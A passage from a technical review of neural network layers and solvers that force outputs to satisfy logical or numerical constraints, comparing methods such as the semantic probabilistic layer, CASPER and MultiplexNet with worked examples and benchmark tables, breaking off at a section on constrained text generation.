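In a mixture, a search that takes the largest alternative can miss the most probable assignment, because several models can give probability to the same assignment. Suppose three models have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first puts all its probability on "cat and animal", and the other two put all of theirs on "dog and animal". The most probable assignment is "dog and animal", with 0.6, but the search compares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and returns "cat and animal". Ahmed and colleagues use this search anyway, because it takes time proportional to the size of the product circuit and they consider exact search a lesser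 concern.

An approximate search may return a less probable answer, but it can't return one that violates the constraint. Every route through the product circuit includes the constraint's value of 0 or 1, so any route to a forbidden assignment has the value 0, and the search picks a route with a positive value. The same holds for the enlarged single circuit because, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, the extra sums don't change which assignments have positive probability.

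### MultiplexNet and lists of allowed regions

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a layer that guarantees that outputs satisfy constraints from a broad class of formulas. It requires the constraint to be written as allowed regions joined by "or", each defined by simple conditions joined by "and". The network has a separate output transformation for each region and a variable that selects among them.

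Their simplest example is a network with one numerical output $\tilde{x}$ and the rule "$x \ge 2$ or $x \le -2$". The two transformations are

$$h_1 = g(\tilde{x}) + 2, \qquad h_2 = -g(-\tilde{x}) - 2, \qquad g(t) = \ln(1 + e^t)$$

Because $g$ is never negative, $h_1$ always falls in the upper region and $h_2$ in the lower one. For a raw output of 0.5, $h_1$ gives 2.97 and $h_2$ gives −2.47, and both satisfy the rule. In training, the network computes the loss for every region and weights it by the probability of choosing that region. The method handles inequalities between sums of numbers, which the 2022 semantic probabilistic layer does not.

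The amount of computation depends on the length of the list. The cat rule needs only two regions, "animal" and "neither cat nor dog". But if the rule is that the two labels in each of 20 pairs must be equal, flipping any single label of an allowed assignment breaks it. Each region can therefore contain only one assignment, and the list has $2^{20}$ entries, about a million. A circuit only needs to compute one small sum per pair and multiply the 20 results. Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge that some formulas need exponentially long lists. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the rule for the Warcraft paths would need billions of entries.

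MultiplexNet's experiments used short lists of alternatives. One used sets of four images of digits, in which the last two digits form the sum of the first two, giving 100 allowed combinations. Without labels, the network learned to identify the digits with 97.5% accuracy across its five best runs, but the result depended on how training started.

Another experiment used CIFAR100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes that are sorted into 20 groups. For example, "maple" and "oak" belong to "trees". The constraint required the network to give a very high probability to one of the groups.

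| Method | Class accuracy | Group accuracy | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| DL2 | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Network designed by hand for this hierarchy | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

MultiplexNet satisfied the constraint on every photograph but chose the wrong group for 14.6% of them. The constraint requires confident predictions, so a network can satisfy it even when its confident prediction is wrong.

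### The 2022 experiments

Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with separate sigmoid outputs and with semantic loss on grid paths, sushi rankings and Warcraft maps. They used the single-circuit design for the paths and rankings and the two-circuit design for the maps. "Entropy" in the table means semantic loss plus the penalty on entropy over allowed assignments.

| Task | Measure | Separate outputs | Semantic loss | Semantic loss and entropy | Semantic probabilistic layer |
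|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | exact match | 5.6% | 28.5% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Grid paths | Hamming score | 85.9% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| Grid paths | valid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | exact match | 1.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| Sushi rankings | Hamming score | 75.8% | 72.4% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
| Sushi rankings | valid | 2.7% | 69.8% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Warcraft maps | exact match | 55.0% | 59.4% | – | 78.2% |
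| Warcraft maps | Hamming score | 97.7% | 97.7% | – | 96.3% |
| Warcraft maps | valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | – | 100% |

The layer's lead in exact matches over the best competing method in the table was largest on the maps, at 18.8 points. The plain network produced a valid path on 56.9% of maps and the right path on 55.0%, so nearly all its failures were broken paths. The layer's gain of 23.2 points over the plain network equals about half of those failures. Ahmed and colleagues also report that the layer's wrong paths cost only slightly more than the best ones, and they show example maps.

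Some of the semantic loss figures differ from those Xu and colleagues reported in 2018. For example, the share of valid paths is 75.2% instead of 69.89%. This may be a copying error, because the paper on entropy regularisation gives 75.2% for semantic loss combined with *ordinary* entropy. These differences don't change the ranking, because the layer leads semantic loss in exact matches by at least 5.8 points on every task.

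The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the constraint and how much from the richer distribution, because they don't include a plain network whose outputs are repaired only at prediction time.

By the paper's count, the Warcraft labels have about $10^{43}$ possible assignments, of which about $10^{10}$ are valid paths. Computing the probability of the true paths was slow, taking 14 seconds per batch of training examples. In a 2026 test with a different encoding of the path rule, Konathala and colleagues found that the layer exceeded their time limit on maps of this size.

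Hierarchy constraints were much easier to compile. The largest hierarchy had 499 classes according to the published paper (an earlier version gave 4,130), and its constraint compiled in seconds into a circuit of about 108 kilobytes. Ahmed and colleagues compared the single-circuit layer with C-HMCNN on twelve of the hierarchical datasets, averaging ten runs.

| Dataset | Exact match, C-HMCNN | Exact match, semantic layer | Hamming score, C-HMCNN | Hamming score, semantic layer |
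|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq, genes | 5.24% | 7.98% | 98.31% | 97.66% |
| Spo, genes | 1.97% | 1.92% | 98.23% | 98.17% |
| Diatoms, microalgae | 48.21% | 58.71% | 99.75% | 99.64% |
| Enron, text | 5.97% | 8.18% | 94.10% | 93.19% |
| ImCLEF07A, medical images | 79.75% | 86.08% | 99.40% | 99.35% |

The semantic layer had more exact matches on eleven of the twelve datasets, all except Spo. Its Hamming score was lower on eleven, by less than one point on each. The paper doesn't report the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure on which C-HMCNN had beaten earlier methods, so it doesn't show which layer is better across thresholds.

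Exact match and Hamming score favor different predictions, which probably explains much of this pattern. Suppose the layer gives 0.4 to "nothing", 0.3 to "cat and animal" and 0.3 to "dog and animal". Predicting "nothing" has the best chance of an exact match, 0.4, and an expected Hamming score of 0.60. Predicting only "animal" can't be an exact match, but it gets two of the three labels right in every case, so its Hamming score is 0.67. The semantic layer returns the most probable assignment, which favors exact matches. A user who cares more about individual labels could threshold each label's probability at 0.5, which gives "animal" in this example. Thresholding still satisfies a hierarchy, because every allowed assignment with "cat" also includes "animal", so "animal" is always at least as probable as "cat".

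## Can projection or a solver enforce constraints over thousands of labels?

The semantic probabilistic layer compares whole assignments, so it needs a circuit that covers every allowed one. For some constraints, that circuit is too large to use. Konathala and colleagues designed their layer, CASPER, to avoid this problem. Like CCN+, it goes through the outputs one at a time in an order the user chooses. CCN+ only handles yes/no labels, so it needs 900 labels for an output with 900 possible values, such as a position on a 30 × 30 map. CASPER treats that output as a single variable with one probability distribution over its values.

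### Moving one variable to the nearest allowed answer

Suppose a network has to name the colour of a shape, and a rule says that the shape is always yellow. The network gives 0.3 to yellow, 0.5 to red and 0.2 to blue, so its answer is red. CASPER replaces these numbers with the nearest distribution in which yellow has the highest probability, where "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. Mathematicians call this a projection. The cheapest change moves yellow and red to their average and leaves blue alone, with a small margin $\epsilon$ to keep yellow ahead. With $\epsilon = 0.01$,

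$$\text{yellow} = \frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01}{2} = 0.405, \qquad \text{red} = 0.405 - 0.01 = 0.395, \qquad \text{blue} = 0.2$$

If the rule allows several values, the layer computes a correction for each and keeps the smallest. Konathala and colleagues prove that the smallest correction is always the one for the allowed value the network rated highest. A program that only needs an answer could therefore skip the projection and take that value. The projected numbers matter in training because a gradient can pass through them.

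Finding the exact projection requires sorting the values, which is slow on a graphics processor. CASPER uses a shortcut that averages the chosen value with every value the network rated at least as high. Suppose the chosen value is yellow, and the network gives 0.1 to yellow, 0.7 to red and 0.2 to blue. Ignoring the margin, the exact projection gives 0.4 to yellow and red and leaves blue at 0.2. The shortcut also includes blue in the average, because 0.2 is more than 0.1, and gives all three colours 1/3. This changes the probabilities more than necessary, but once the margin is included, yellow still wins by that margin. On a task with 256 digits, one pass through the training data took 62 seconds with the shortcut and 815 seconds with a general optimisation program computing the projection.

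### Fixing many variables in order

With several variables, the choice for one can leave another with no allowed value. CASPER prevents this by compiling the rules in advance, much as CCN+ does, but with clauses that list values. Suppose big shapes are always circles and red shapes are always squares:

- the size is small, or the shape is a circle
- the colour is yellow or blue, or the shape is a square

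With the order size, colour, shape, the compiler starts with the last variable, shape. One clause can require a circle and the other a square, but no shape is both, so at least one of the clauses' other conditions must hold. This gives a new clause, "the size is small, or the colour is yellow or blue", which means that nothing can be both big and red. The general rule is *signed resolution*. It combines "$Y$ is in $S$, or $C$" with "$Y$ is in $S'$, or $D$" into "$Y$ is in both $S$ and $S'$, or $C$, or $D$". If $S$ and $S'$ have no value in common, only "$C$ or $D$" remains.

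With more than two values per variable, the compiler can't just compare clauses in pairs. For example, three clauses might require "circle or square", "square or triangle" and "circle or triangle" of the same object. Any two of them leave one possible shape, but all three leave none.

At prediction time, the layer goes through the variables in order and finds which values of each the compiled clauses still allow, given its earlier choices. It keeps the network's top value if that is allowed and otherwise projects onto the allowed values. In the example, a network that is confident of "big" and "red" ends up with "big", its second choice of colour, and "circle". The derived clauses ensure that some value is always left, so the result satisfies the constraint for any scores and any order. Each step depends only on the values chosen earlier and not on the adjusted probabilities, so errors from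 the shortcut can't build up.

As with CCN+, the order affects the answer. The table shows two outputs from earlier sections for a photograph with the labels cat, dog and animal, and the probability of each answer under the independence assumption.

| Network's output (cat, dog, animal) | "Cat" first | "Animal" first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.1, 0.05 | cat, animal (0.025) | nothing (0.385) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 | cat, animal (0.288) | nothing (0.108) |

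In the first row, if the layer starts with "cat", it accepts that label because 0.55 is above one half, and this forces "animal" to be true even though the network gave it only 0.05. If it starts with "animal", it rejects that label, which rules out "cat". The most probable allowed assignment is "nothing" in the first row and "cat, animal" in the second, so neither order finds the best answer for both photographs. The layer never reconsiders an early choice, even when that choice forces unlikely values on later labels.

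### Conflict width

The layer takes little computation to run once the clauses exist, but producing them can take a great deal. For each variable, the compiler must find the combinations of earlier values that would leave it with no allowed value. Konathala and colleagues measure the difficulty by the *conflict width* of a variable order. The calculation starts with a graph that connects any two variables sharing a clause. It then goes through the variables from last to first and, for each one, connects all of its earlier neighbors to each other. The conflict width is the largest number of earlier neighbors that any variable has in the resulting graph.

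In the cat rule, if "animal" comes last, it has two earlier neighbours, "cat" and "dog", so the width is 2. If "animal" comes first, the others each have one earlier neighbour, so the width is 1. With the best order, the conflict width equals the treewidth.

For $r$ clauses over $n$ variables with at most $k$ values each, and conflict width $w$, compilation takes time of order

$$(r + n)\, k^{\,w+1}$$

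With ten values per variable, the factor $k^{w+1}$ is 1,000 at width 2 and 100 billion at width 10. The number of variables only multiplies this factor, so thousands of variables are manageable when each is tied to only a few earlier ones.

In Sudoku, each of the 81 cells shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the last cell in any ordering has 20 earlier neighbours. Assigning any of nine digits to each neighbour gives $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, combinations. The paper calls compiling the whole board intractable and instead enforces "no repeated digit" separately in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A single group is easy because the first eight cells use at most eight digits, so one is always left for the ninth. On the full board, a cell's 20 neighbours can use all nine digits, leaving none for that cell.

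Maps have a similar problem, because the width grows with the side of the map if each variable records whether a square belongs to the path. Konathala and colleagues instead describe the route as a walk, with one variable for each step whose value is the square occupied at that step. Each square only has to be next to the previous one, so the width is 1 for a map of any size. However, a walk can visit the same square twice. Forbidding this would require constraints between every pair of steps, so the system removes loops afterwards. On a 3 × 3 map with squares numbered from 0 to 8, the walk 0, 1, 4, 3, 0, 3, 6, 7, 8 becomes 0, 3, 6, 7, 8. Removing a loop leaves a connected path, so the final answer is guaranteed to be valid.

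Even with this encoding, the 30 × 30 map first took 32 hours to compile. The researchers cut this to 16 minutes by removing, for each step, every square that the walk could not have reached by then or from which it could no longer reach the goal in time. According to the paper, CASPER needs no problem-specific engineering beyond specifying the constraint. That is true of the layer itself, but someone has to find a specification with a small conflict width, and for the maps this took considerable ingenuity.

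### The lost gradient

Averaging values in the projection removes part of the training signal. For the yellow shape, the layer changed yellow from 0.3 to 0.405 and red from 0.5 to 0.395. Cross-entropy on the layer's output is $-\ln 0.405$, and minimizing it raises the output for yellow. But that output depends only on the sum of the network's values for yellow and red, so the gradient is −1.23 for both. Training therefore raises yellow and red equally at the expense of blue, and doesn't correct the network's ranking of red above yellow.

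When the layer changes a yes/no label, it discards the network's original probabilities. To change "animal" from no to yes, for example, it replaces 0.05 for yes and 0.95 for no with values just above and just below 0.5, and it would use the same two values whatever the original numbers were. A small change in the network's output then has no effect on the loss.

Konathala and colleagues fix this with a second penalty, which is half the squared distance between the network's output and the corrected output, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Its gradient is $\lambda$ times the original value minus the corrected one:

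| Colour | Original | Corrected | Gradient from cross-entropy | Gradient from the penalty ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.3 | 0.405 | −1.23 | −0.105 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.395 | −1.23 | +0.105 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty raises yellow and lowers red, which is the part of the signal that the projection removed. It doesn't use the true labels, so if the layer corrects a prediction to the wrong allowed value, the penalty pulls the network toward that value too.

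### Paths on maps

In the main experiment, the network must find the path with the lowest total weight from the top left corner of a Warcraft map to the bottom right. All methods use the same type of image network and 10,000 training maps of each size. "Valid" is the share of test maps where the output is a connected path to the goal, and "optimal" is the share where that path also has the lowest possible weight. CTSketch and Scallop are neurosymbolic systems that approximate the logical calculation to save time. Neither enforces the path rule on the final output in this experiment.

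| Method | 12 × 12 valid | 12 × 12 optimal | 30 × 30 valid | 30 × 30 optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Scallop | 66.1% | 63.6% | timeout | timeout |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timeout | timeout |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| CASPER in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
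| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER without the penalty | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 11.0% |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

CASPER's guarantee made it the only method to produce valid paths on every large map, but nearly nine in ten of those paths were not the lowest-cost path, and about 60% cost over 10% more than it. On the small maps, CASPER trained about 17 times faster than CCN+, taking 12 seconds per pass through the data compared with 203.

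Almost all the gain comes from applying the layer at prediction time. Adding it to an already trained network gave 78.3% optimal paths on the small maps, and training with it as well gave 78.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A network trained with the layer did no better than the plain network once the layer was removed. The penalty added only 1.2 points on the small maps and 1.1 on the large ones, where results varied by more than a point from run to run.

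The network scores each square once, with no indication of when to visit it, so nothing in the scores favored moving forward. The walks went back and forth along a high-scoring corridor until the step limit forced them to the goal, which they reached at the last permitted step on every test map. Removing the loops then produced a sensible path. When the network had separate outputs for each step, nearly all walks went to the goal without revisiting a square, but about 70% of paths on small maps were optimal.

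They attribute the low score on large maps to the network. To check, they searched for the best path that only moves down or right, using the scores from the network with separate outputs. This path was optimal on 6.3% of maps, about the same as the 7% the layer got with those scores. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because an optimal path sometimes has to go up or left.

### Sums and Sudoku

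In the second experiment, the network reads a set of handwritten digits and predicts their total. The constraint is that the digits add up to the total. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the network predicts the right total.

| Number of digits | CASPER accuracy | CTSketch accuracy | CASPER, seconds per pass | CTSketch, seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
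| 16 | 84.5% | 82.4% | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 64 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| 256 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 1,024 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 240.3 | 239.2 |

The semantic probabilistic layer and CCN+ finished only the two-digit version. CASPER's running time grows slightly more slowly than the number of digits, so the layer scales. Its accuracy falls as digits are added because one misread digit usually makes the total wrong, and a network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly would get all 256 right only 28% of the time.

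This task is a weak test of the guarantee because CTSketch reads the digits and adds them with ordinary arithmetic, so its total also always matches its digits. When one output is a simple function of the others, computing it directly gives the same guarantee without a constraint layer.

The Sudoku experiment uses boards with handwritten digits as clues. One network reads the clues and a second fills in the board. A third then blanks out cells that look unreliable, and a conventional logic program completes the board. CASPER acts on the output of the second network. Before the last two stages, 66.0% of boards were fully correct with CASPER and 25.2% with CTSketch, the best competitor. After them, the figures were 84.7% and 81.0%. When a language model trained on Sudoku boards replaced the second network, CASPER got 65.3% and CTSketch 25.4% before the last two stages, and 81.8% and 80.0% after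 them.

The 66.0% also reflects the effect of splitting the constraint into 27 parts. A Sudoku normally has only one solution, so each of the 34% of boards that are incorrect must break a rule or contradict a clue. The layer's proof covers only constraints compiled together, so a correction in one row can create a repeated digit in a column.

### What the timeouts show

Konathala and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than 5 seconds per training example, a generous limit, since a single pass through 10,000 maps at that speed takes 14 hours. The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit on 12 × 12 maps. Yet Ahmed and colleagues had handled maps of that size in 2022 and reported 14 seconds per batch, which is under the limit for any batch of three or more maps.

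The difference probably lies in the encoding. Ahmed and colleagues compiled a rule about which squares the path covers and allowed at most 29 steps. Konathala and colleagues rebuilt the layer on their walk encoding, which has a separate yes/no label for every possible move at every step, allows up to 143 steps and includes walks that revisit squares. This gives most methods in the comparison the same rule, but the encoding suits a layer that fixes one step at a time. The timeout shows that the semantic probabilistic layer can't handle this version of the rule, but it is little evidence about the version the layer was built for. The longer limit does have the advantage of never excluding a correct path for being too long.

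The closest available comparison is between the two papers' own results. Both papers use the same type of image network and report how often the predicted path exactly matches the true one.

| Paper and layer | Plain network | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, semantic probabilistic layer | 55.0% | 78.2% |
| Konathala and colleagues, CASPER | 58.5% | 73.9% |

CASPER's 78.7% is a different measure from exact match, because a map can have several optimal paths. On exact matches, Ahmed and colleagues' older layer did better and improved more over its plain network. This doesn't prove that the older layer is better on small maps, because the experiments differ in training details and in how they encode a path. It has no such result on 30 × 30 maps, where its circuit would probably be far too large.

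The comparison also leaves out systems that predict each square's traversal weight and pass the weights to a shortest-path program. Konathala and colleagues exclude them because the program, rather than the network, chooses the path, though they call this approach a strong alternative. It is a sensible first choice for someone who only needs good routes, since a shortest-path program always returns a valid path and takes a fraction of a second on a map with 900 squares.

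### Repair by a solver

Buleshnyi and colleagues use a more general program, an optimising satisfiability solver called RC2, which can do the same job for any propositional constraint. An ordinary satisfiability solver looks for any assignment that satisfies every clause. An optimising solver takes *hard* clauses, which must hold, and *soft* clauses, which it may break for a penalty, and finds the assignment with the lowest total penalty. For repair, the constraint supplies the hard clauses, and each label supplies one soft clause, which is broken if the network's answer for that label changes. With equal penalties, the solver returns the allowed assignment that changes the fewest labels.

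If the network outputs 0.55 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.05 for animal, thresholding gives "cat, no dog, no animal". The solver first checks whether it can keep all three answers, but "cat" and "no animal" contradict each other. It then looks for a solution that changes only one answer. Dropping "cat" and adding "animal" both qualify, so they tie.

Unequal penalties can break the tie. If the penalty for changing label $i$ is the size of its score, $|a_i|$, the solver returns the most probable allowed assignment under the independence assumption, because changing a label from its more likely value divides the assignment's probability by $e^{|a_i|}$. Here, the penalty is 0.20 for dropping "cat" and 2.94 for adding "animal", so the solver returns "nothing". CASPER finds this answer only if "animal" comes early enough in the order.

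The solver runs a new search for each output, so it never needs to compile the constraint. It can therefore handle all the rules of a Sudoku board at once, which CASPER's compiler can't. If a rule changes, the user edits the formula, and the next prediction follows the new version.

Repair also needs no retraining. It uses only the network's final answers, plus its scores if the penalties for changing labels depend on them, so it works even when the user can't see or change the network's weights. If the network's answer already satisfies the constraint, the solver returns it unchanged, because keeping every label incurs no penalty. CASPER has the same property, and its 78.3% result on the maps shows that a layer designed for training can also work as a repair step.

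The drawback of a solver is that its running time is unpredictable. Finding the best allowed assignment is intractable in general, so some inputs may take far longer than others. Solvers tend to be quick when the network's answer breaks only a few rules or the constraint splits into small, separate parts. They tend to be slow when many interlocking rules conflict with confident predictions. An application with a deadline needs a fallback, such as passing the case to a person.

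Solver speed matters much more in training than at test time. Konathala and colleagues trained on 10,000 Warcraft maps for up to 300 passes, which would mean up to three million solver calls. At a tenth of a second per call, that is 83 hours. Repairing the 1,000 test maps once would take under two minutes.

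## Can the guarantee cover numbers and generated text?

Most of the methods described so far choose each label's value from a fixed list. Many networks instead output numbers, such as a price or a position on a map, or text. A program can't list all the allowed numbers, because there are infinitely many, and a list of all the allowed texts would be far too long.

### Rules about numbers

A linear inequality compares a weighted sum of outputs with a constant. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives an example from medical records, where a patient's highest haemoglobin level must be at least as large as the lowest. Joining such inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" gives a language that can express many more constraints, called quantifier-free linear real arithmetic.

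Inequalities joined only by "and" always define a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it. With "or", the region can have holes or fall into separate pieces. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, use a small example in two dimensions. Both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and the point must stay out of a triangle with corners (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The triangle could be a building on a square map. A point on the map is outside the building if it is below the bottom wall or beyond one of the sloping walls:

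$$y_2 \le -0.5 \;\;\lor\;\; y_2 \ge 2y_1 + 0.5 \;\;\lor\;\; y_2 \ge -2y_1 + 0.5$$

The points (−0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0) are both allowed, but their midpoint is inside the building. A network that minimises its average squared error on people who walk past on either side could therefore learn to predict a position indoors.

### Correcting numbers in order

Stoian and Giunchiglia's *disjunctive refinement layer* extends CCN+ to numbers. It goes through the outputs in a chosen order and moves any number that the rules forbid, given the earlier outputs, to the nearest allowed value.

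Suppose the network predicts (0.2, 0), just inside the building's right wall. If the layer processes $y_1$ first, it keeps $y_1$ at 0.2. The rule then requires $y_2$ to be at most −0.5 or at least 0.1, so the layer returns (0.2, 0.1). If it processes $y_2$ first, it keeps $y_2$ at 0 and moves $y_1$ to 0.25. Neither order finds the nearest allowed point by straight-line distance, which is (0.24, 0.02).

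As in CCN+, a compiler derives extra rules before training, so that early choices never leave a later number without an allowed value. Suppose a record contains a minimum, a maximum and an average, and the rules require the average to be at least the minimum and at most the maximum. If the layer sets the average last, it must first ensure that the minimum doesn't exceed the maximum, although neither rule requires this by itself. The compiler derives this extra rule by combining each lower limit on the average with each upper limit. This is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which Stoian and Giunchiglia generalise to inequalities joined by "or". They prove that the layer's output satisfies the rules for any network output and any order of the numbers, as long as the rules have at least one solution.

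Tests of the layer used five programs that generate artificial tables and five real datasets. Without the layer, more than half of the generated rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 combinations of program and dataset, and on a dataset of house sales, every row from every program did. With the layer, the violation rate was 0% in every combination. An earlier layer that handles only inequalities joined by "and" left violation rates above 50% in five combinations.

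Discarding rows that violate the constraints also guarantees consistency, but on the house data it produced no usable rows in 24 hours. On the other four datasets, generating 1,000 rows took 0.37 to 1.54 seconds with discarding and 0.10 to 0.22 seconds with the layer. To measure how useful the rows were, Stoian and Giunchiglia trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real data. The layer raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in 19 of 20 comparisons, while discarding lowered it in 17.

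The layer moves every output it corrects to the edge of the allowed region. For example, one rule for housing data requires prices in two zip codes to exceed $400,000. If price comes after zip code in the layer's variable order, the layer raises all lower prices there to the same value, just above $400,000. Training with the layer in place can reduce this effect.

Compilation is the main obstacle, because the number of derived inequalities can grow faster than any polynomial. In tests by Buleshnyi and colleagues, compilation timed out once the rules had more than two clauses per variable, while a solver that searches for the nearest allowed point handled every setting. The layer also increased the prediction error in these tests.

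### Probabilities over an allowed region

A single corrected point gives no indication of how likely the alternatives are. Kurscheidt and colleagues' *probabilistic algebraic layer* carries the semantic probabilistic layer over to numbers. The network outputs a probability density $q$ over the whole map, and the layer removes the forbidden part and divides the rest by its total:

$$Z(x) = \int_{\text{allowed}} q(y \mid x)\, dy$$

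This integral takes the place of the weighted model count, and computing it exactly is #P-hard in general.

The layer makes the integral manageable by using polynomials for $q$. In the map example, suppose $q = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 y_2$, where the network chooses the two coefficients for each input. The allowed region has area 3.5, and the integral of $y_2$ over it is 1/12. Therefore

$$Z = 3.5\,\lambda_0 + \tfrac{1}{12}\,\lambda_1$$

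for every input. With both coefficients at 0.25, $Z$ is 0.896, so the network had put about 10% of its probability inside the building. The program computes the two integrals once, before training, and each later input needs only a weighted sum. Real applications use more flexible polynomials, built from squares so that the density can't be negative. To integrate them, the program cuts the allowed region into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and applies a rule that is exact on each piece.

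The main experiment used aerial recordings of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford campus. In two scenes, Kurscheidt and colleagues marked the areas where nobody can walk, then trained networks to predict a traveller's later positions from five earlier ones. They compared their layer with a network that outputs a mixture of 50 bell curves and with DeepSeaProbLog, an existing neurosymbolic system whose training rewards probability inside the allowed region. A higher log-likelihood means the model gave more probability to where people went.

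| Method | Probability in forbidden areas (scene 1, scene 2) | Log-likelihood (scene 1, scene 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic algebraic layer | 0%, 0% | −2.08, −2.23 |
| Mixture of 50 bell curves | 21%, 15% | −2.64, −2.39 |
| DeepSeaProbLog | 49%, 36% | −3.87, −3.61 |

The layer was better on both measures. The DeepSeaProbLog figures understate how well the system would do in use, because they were measured on its distribution before a final step that rejects forbidden samples. The largest integral took 17 seconds to compute on one graphics processor, but the problem had only two dimensions. The method becomes much slower as the number of outputs grows, and each new map needs a new set of integrals.

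As with the semantic probabilistic layer, samples obey the rule, but some summaries of the distribution, such as its mean, may not. If the density is uniform over the allowed part of the example map, the mean position is (0, 0.024), which is inside the building.

### Rules that depend on the input

Some rules apply only in certain situations. The main example in *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) is a cooling system with a fan, a chiller and a pump. When it is hot outside, either the chiller must run at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more. Six other rules depend on conditions such as humidity and maintenance. For each input, the layer finds the rules that apply and moves the network's output to the allowed point with the smallest total change. It moves the prediction (0.2, 0) on the map to (0.25, 0). The layer does not need an order for the outputs.

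Finding that point is difficult because the allowed region may be in separate pieces, while fast optimisation programs need a convex region. Suppose an output between 0 and 10 must be at most 3 or at least 7, and the network predicts 4.5. The smallest convex region containing both pieces is the whole range from 0 to 10, which includes the forbidden value 4.5.

Pal and Li avoid this by adding the distance from the network's prediction as an extra dimension before they fill in the gap. The best point of the lower piece is then (3, 1.5), meaning the value 3 at distance 1.5, and the best point of the upper piece is (7, 2.5). Filling the gap adds mixtures of these two points. The mixture at 4.5 has a recorded distance of 1.875, which is more than the 1.5 recorded at 3, so the program returns 3.

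If the network predicts 5, both pieces are at distance 2, and so is every mixture between them. The program could then return the forbidden value 5. The guarantee therefore holds only if the program returns a corner of the region, as the simplex method does. The guarantee also fails if the rules that apply to an input contradict each other, because the layer then returns the network's own output. In their artificial tasks, Buleshnyi and colleagues use a solver to check that every possible input has at least one allowed output.

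When several rules apply, the full method must consider every combination of their alternatives. With ten rules of two alternatives each, there are up to 1,024 combinations, and one prediction took 0.92 seconds. A faster version that treats each rule separately took 0.008 seconds, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions satisfy the rules. On the cooling task, where at most five rules applied at once, the full method took about 29 milliseconds per prediction, versus less than a microsecond for the plain network. The full method's predictions satisfied the rules on every test input, including inputs from hotter and more humid conditions than in training.

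The results of the second experiment are less clear. The network had to classify blood cells from their gene activity, with rules such as "if these marker genes are active, one of these cell types must get a high probability". The main text reports 100% rule satisfaction, but the appendix tables give between 88% and 95%, depending on the size of the training set. Contradictory rules may explain part of the gap, although Pal and Li say they excluded the affected cells from the count. A baseline that simply follows the rules reached 98% in the same tables. The layer helped accuracy most when data were scarce. With 12 training cells, it raised the average F1 score across cell types from 0.23 to 0.33, but with 469 cells the plain network scored higher, at 0.71 against 0.67.

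### Why text is harder

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This removes the independence assumption, but it makes even very simple probabilities hard to compute. With independent outputs, the network directly outputs the probability that the 21st token is "cat". With a language model, that probability is a sum over every possible choice of the first 20 tokens, which is about $10^{94}$ choices for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that computing the probability of a single output is #P-hard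 for such models. A small circuit for the constraint therefore no longer makes $Z$ easy to compute.

The same sum stands in the way of writing text that obeys a rule. To keep the model's own preferences among the allowed texts, a program has to choose each token with probability proportional to

$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{rule will hold} \mid \text{text so far, token})$$

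The second factor depends on everything the model might write afterwards. Suppose a two-word sentence must end in "barks". The model starts with "Cat" with probability 0.9 and "Dog" with probability 0.1. It continues with "barks" 1% of the time after "Cat" and 90% of the time after "Dog". "Cat barks" then has probability 0.009 and "Dog barks" 0.09, so a program that samples valid sentences in proportion to the model's probabilities should write "Dog barks" 91% of the time.

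The usual method, *token masking*, only checks whether the second factor is zero. It removes every token after which the rule can no longer hold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Both "Cat" and "Dog" can lead to "barks", so the text still starts with "Cat" 90% of the time, and the output must then be "Cat barks". *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) lists XGrammar among the tools that work this way. Masking is fast and gives a hard guarantee if the check accounts for the length limit. Otherwise the text could reach the limit before it satisfies the rule.

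### Approximating the probability

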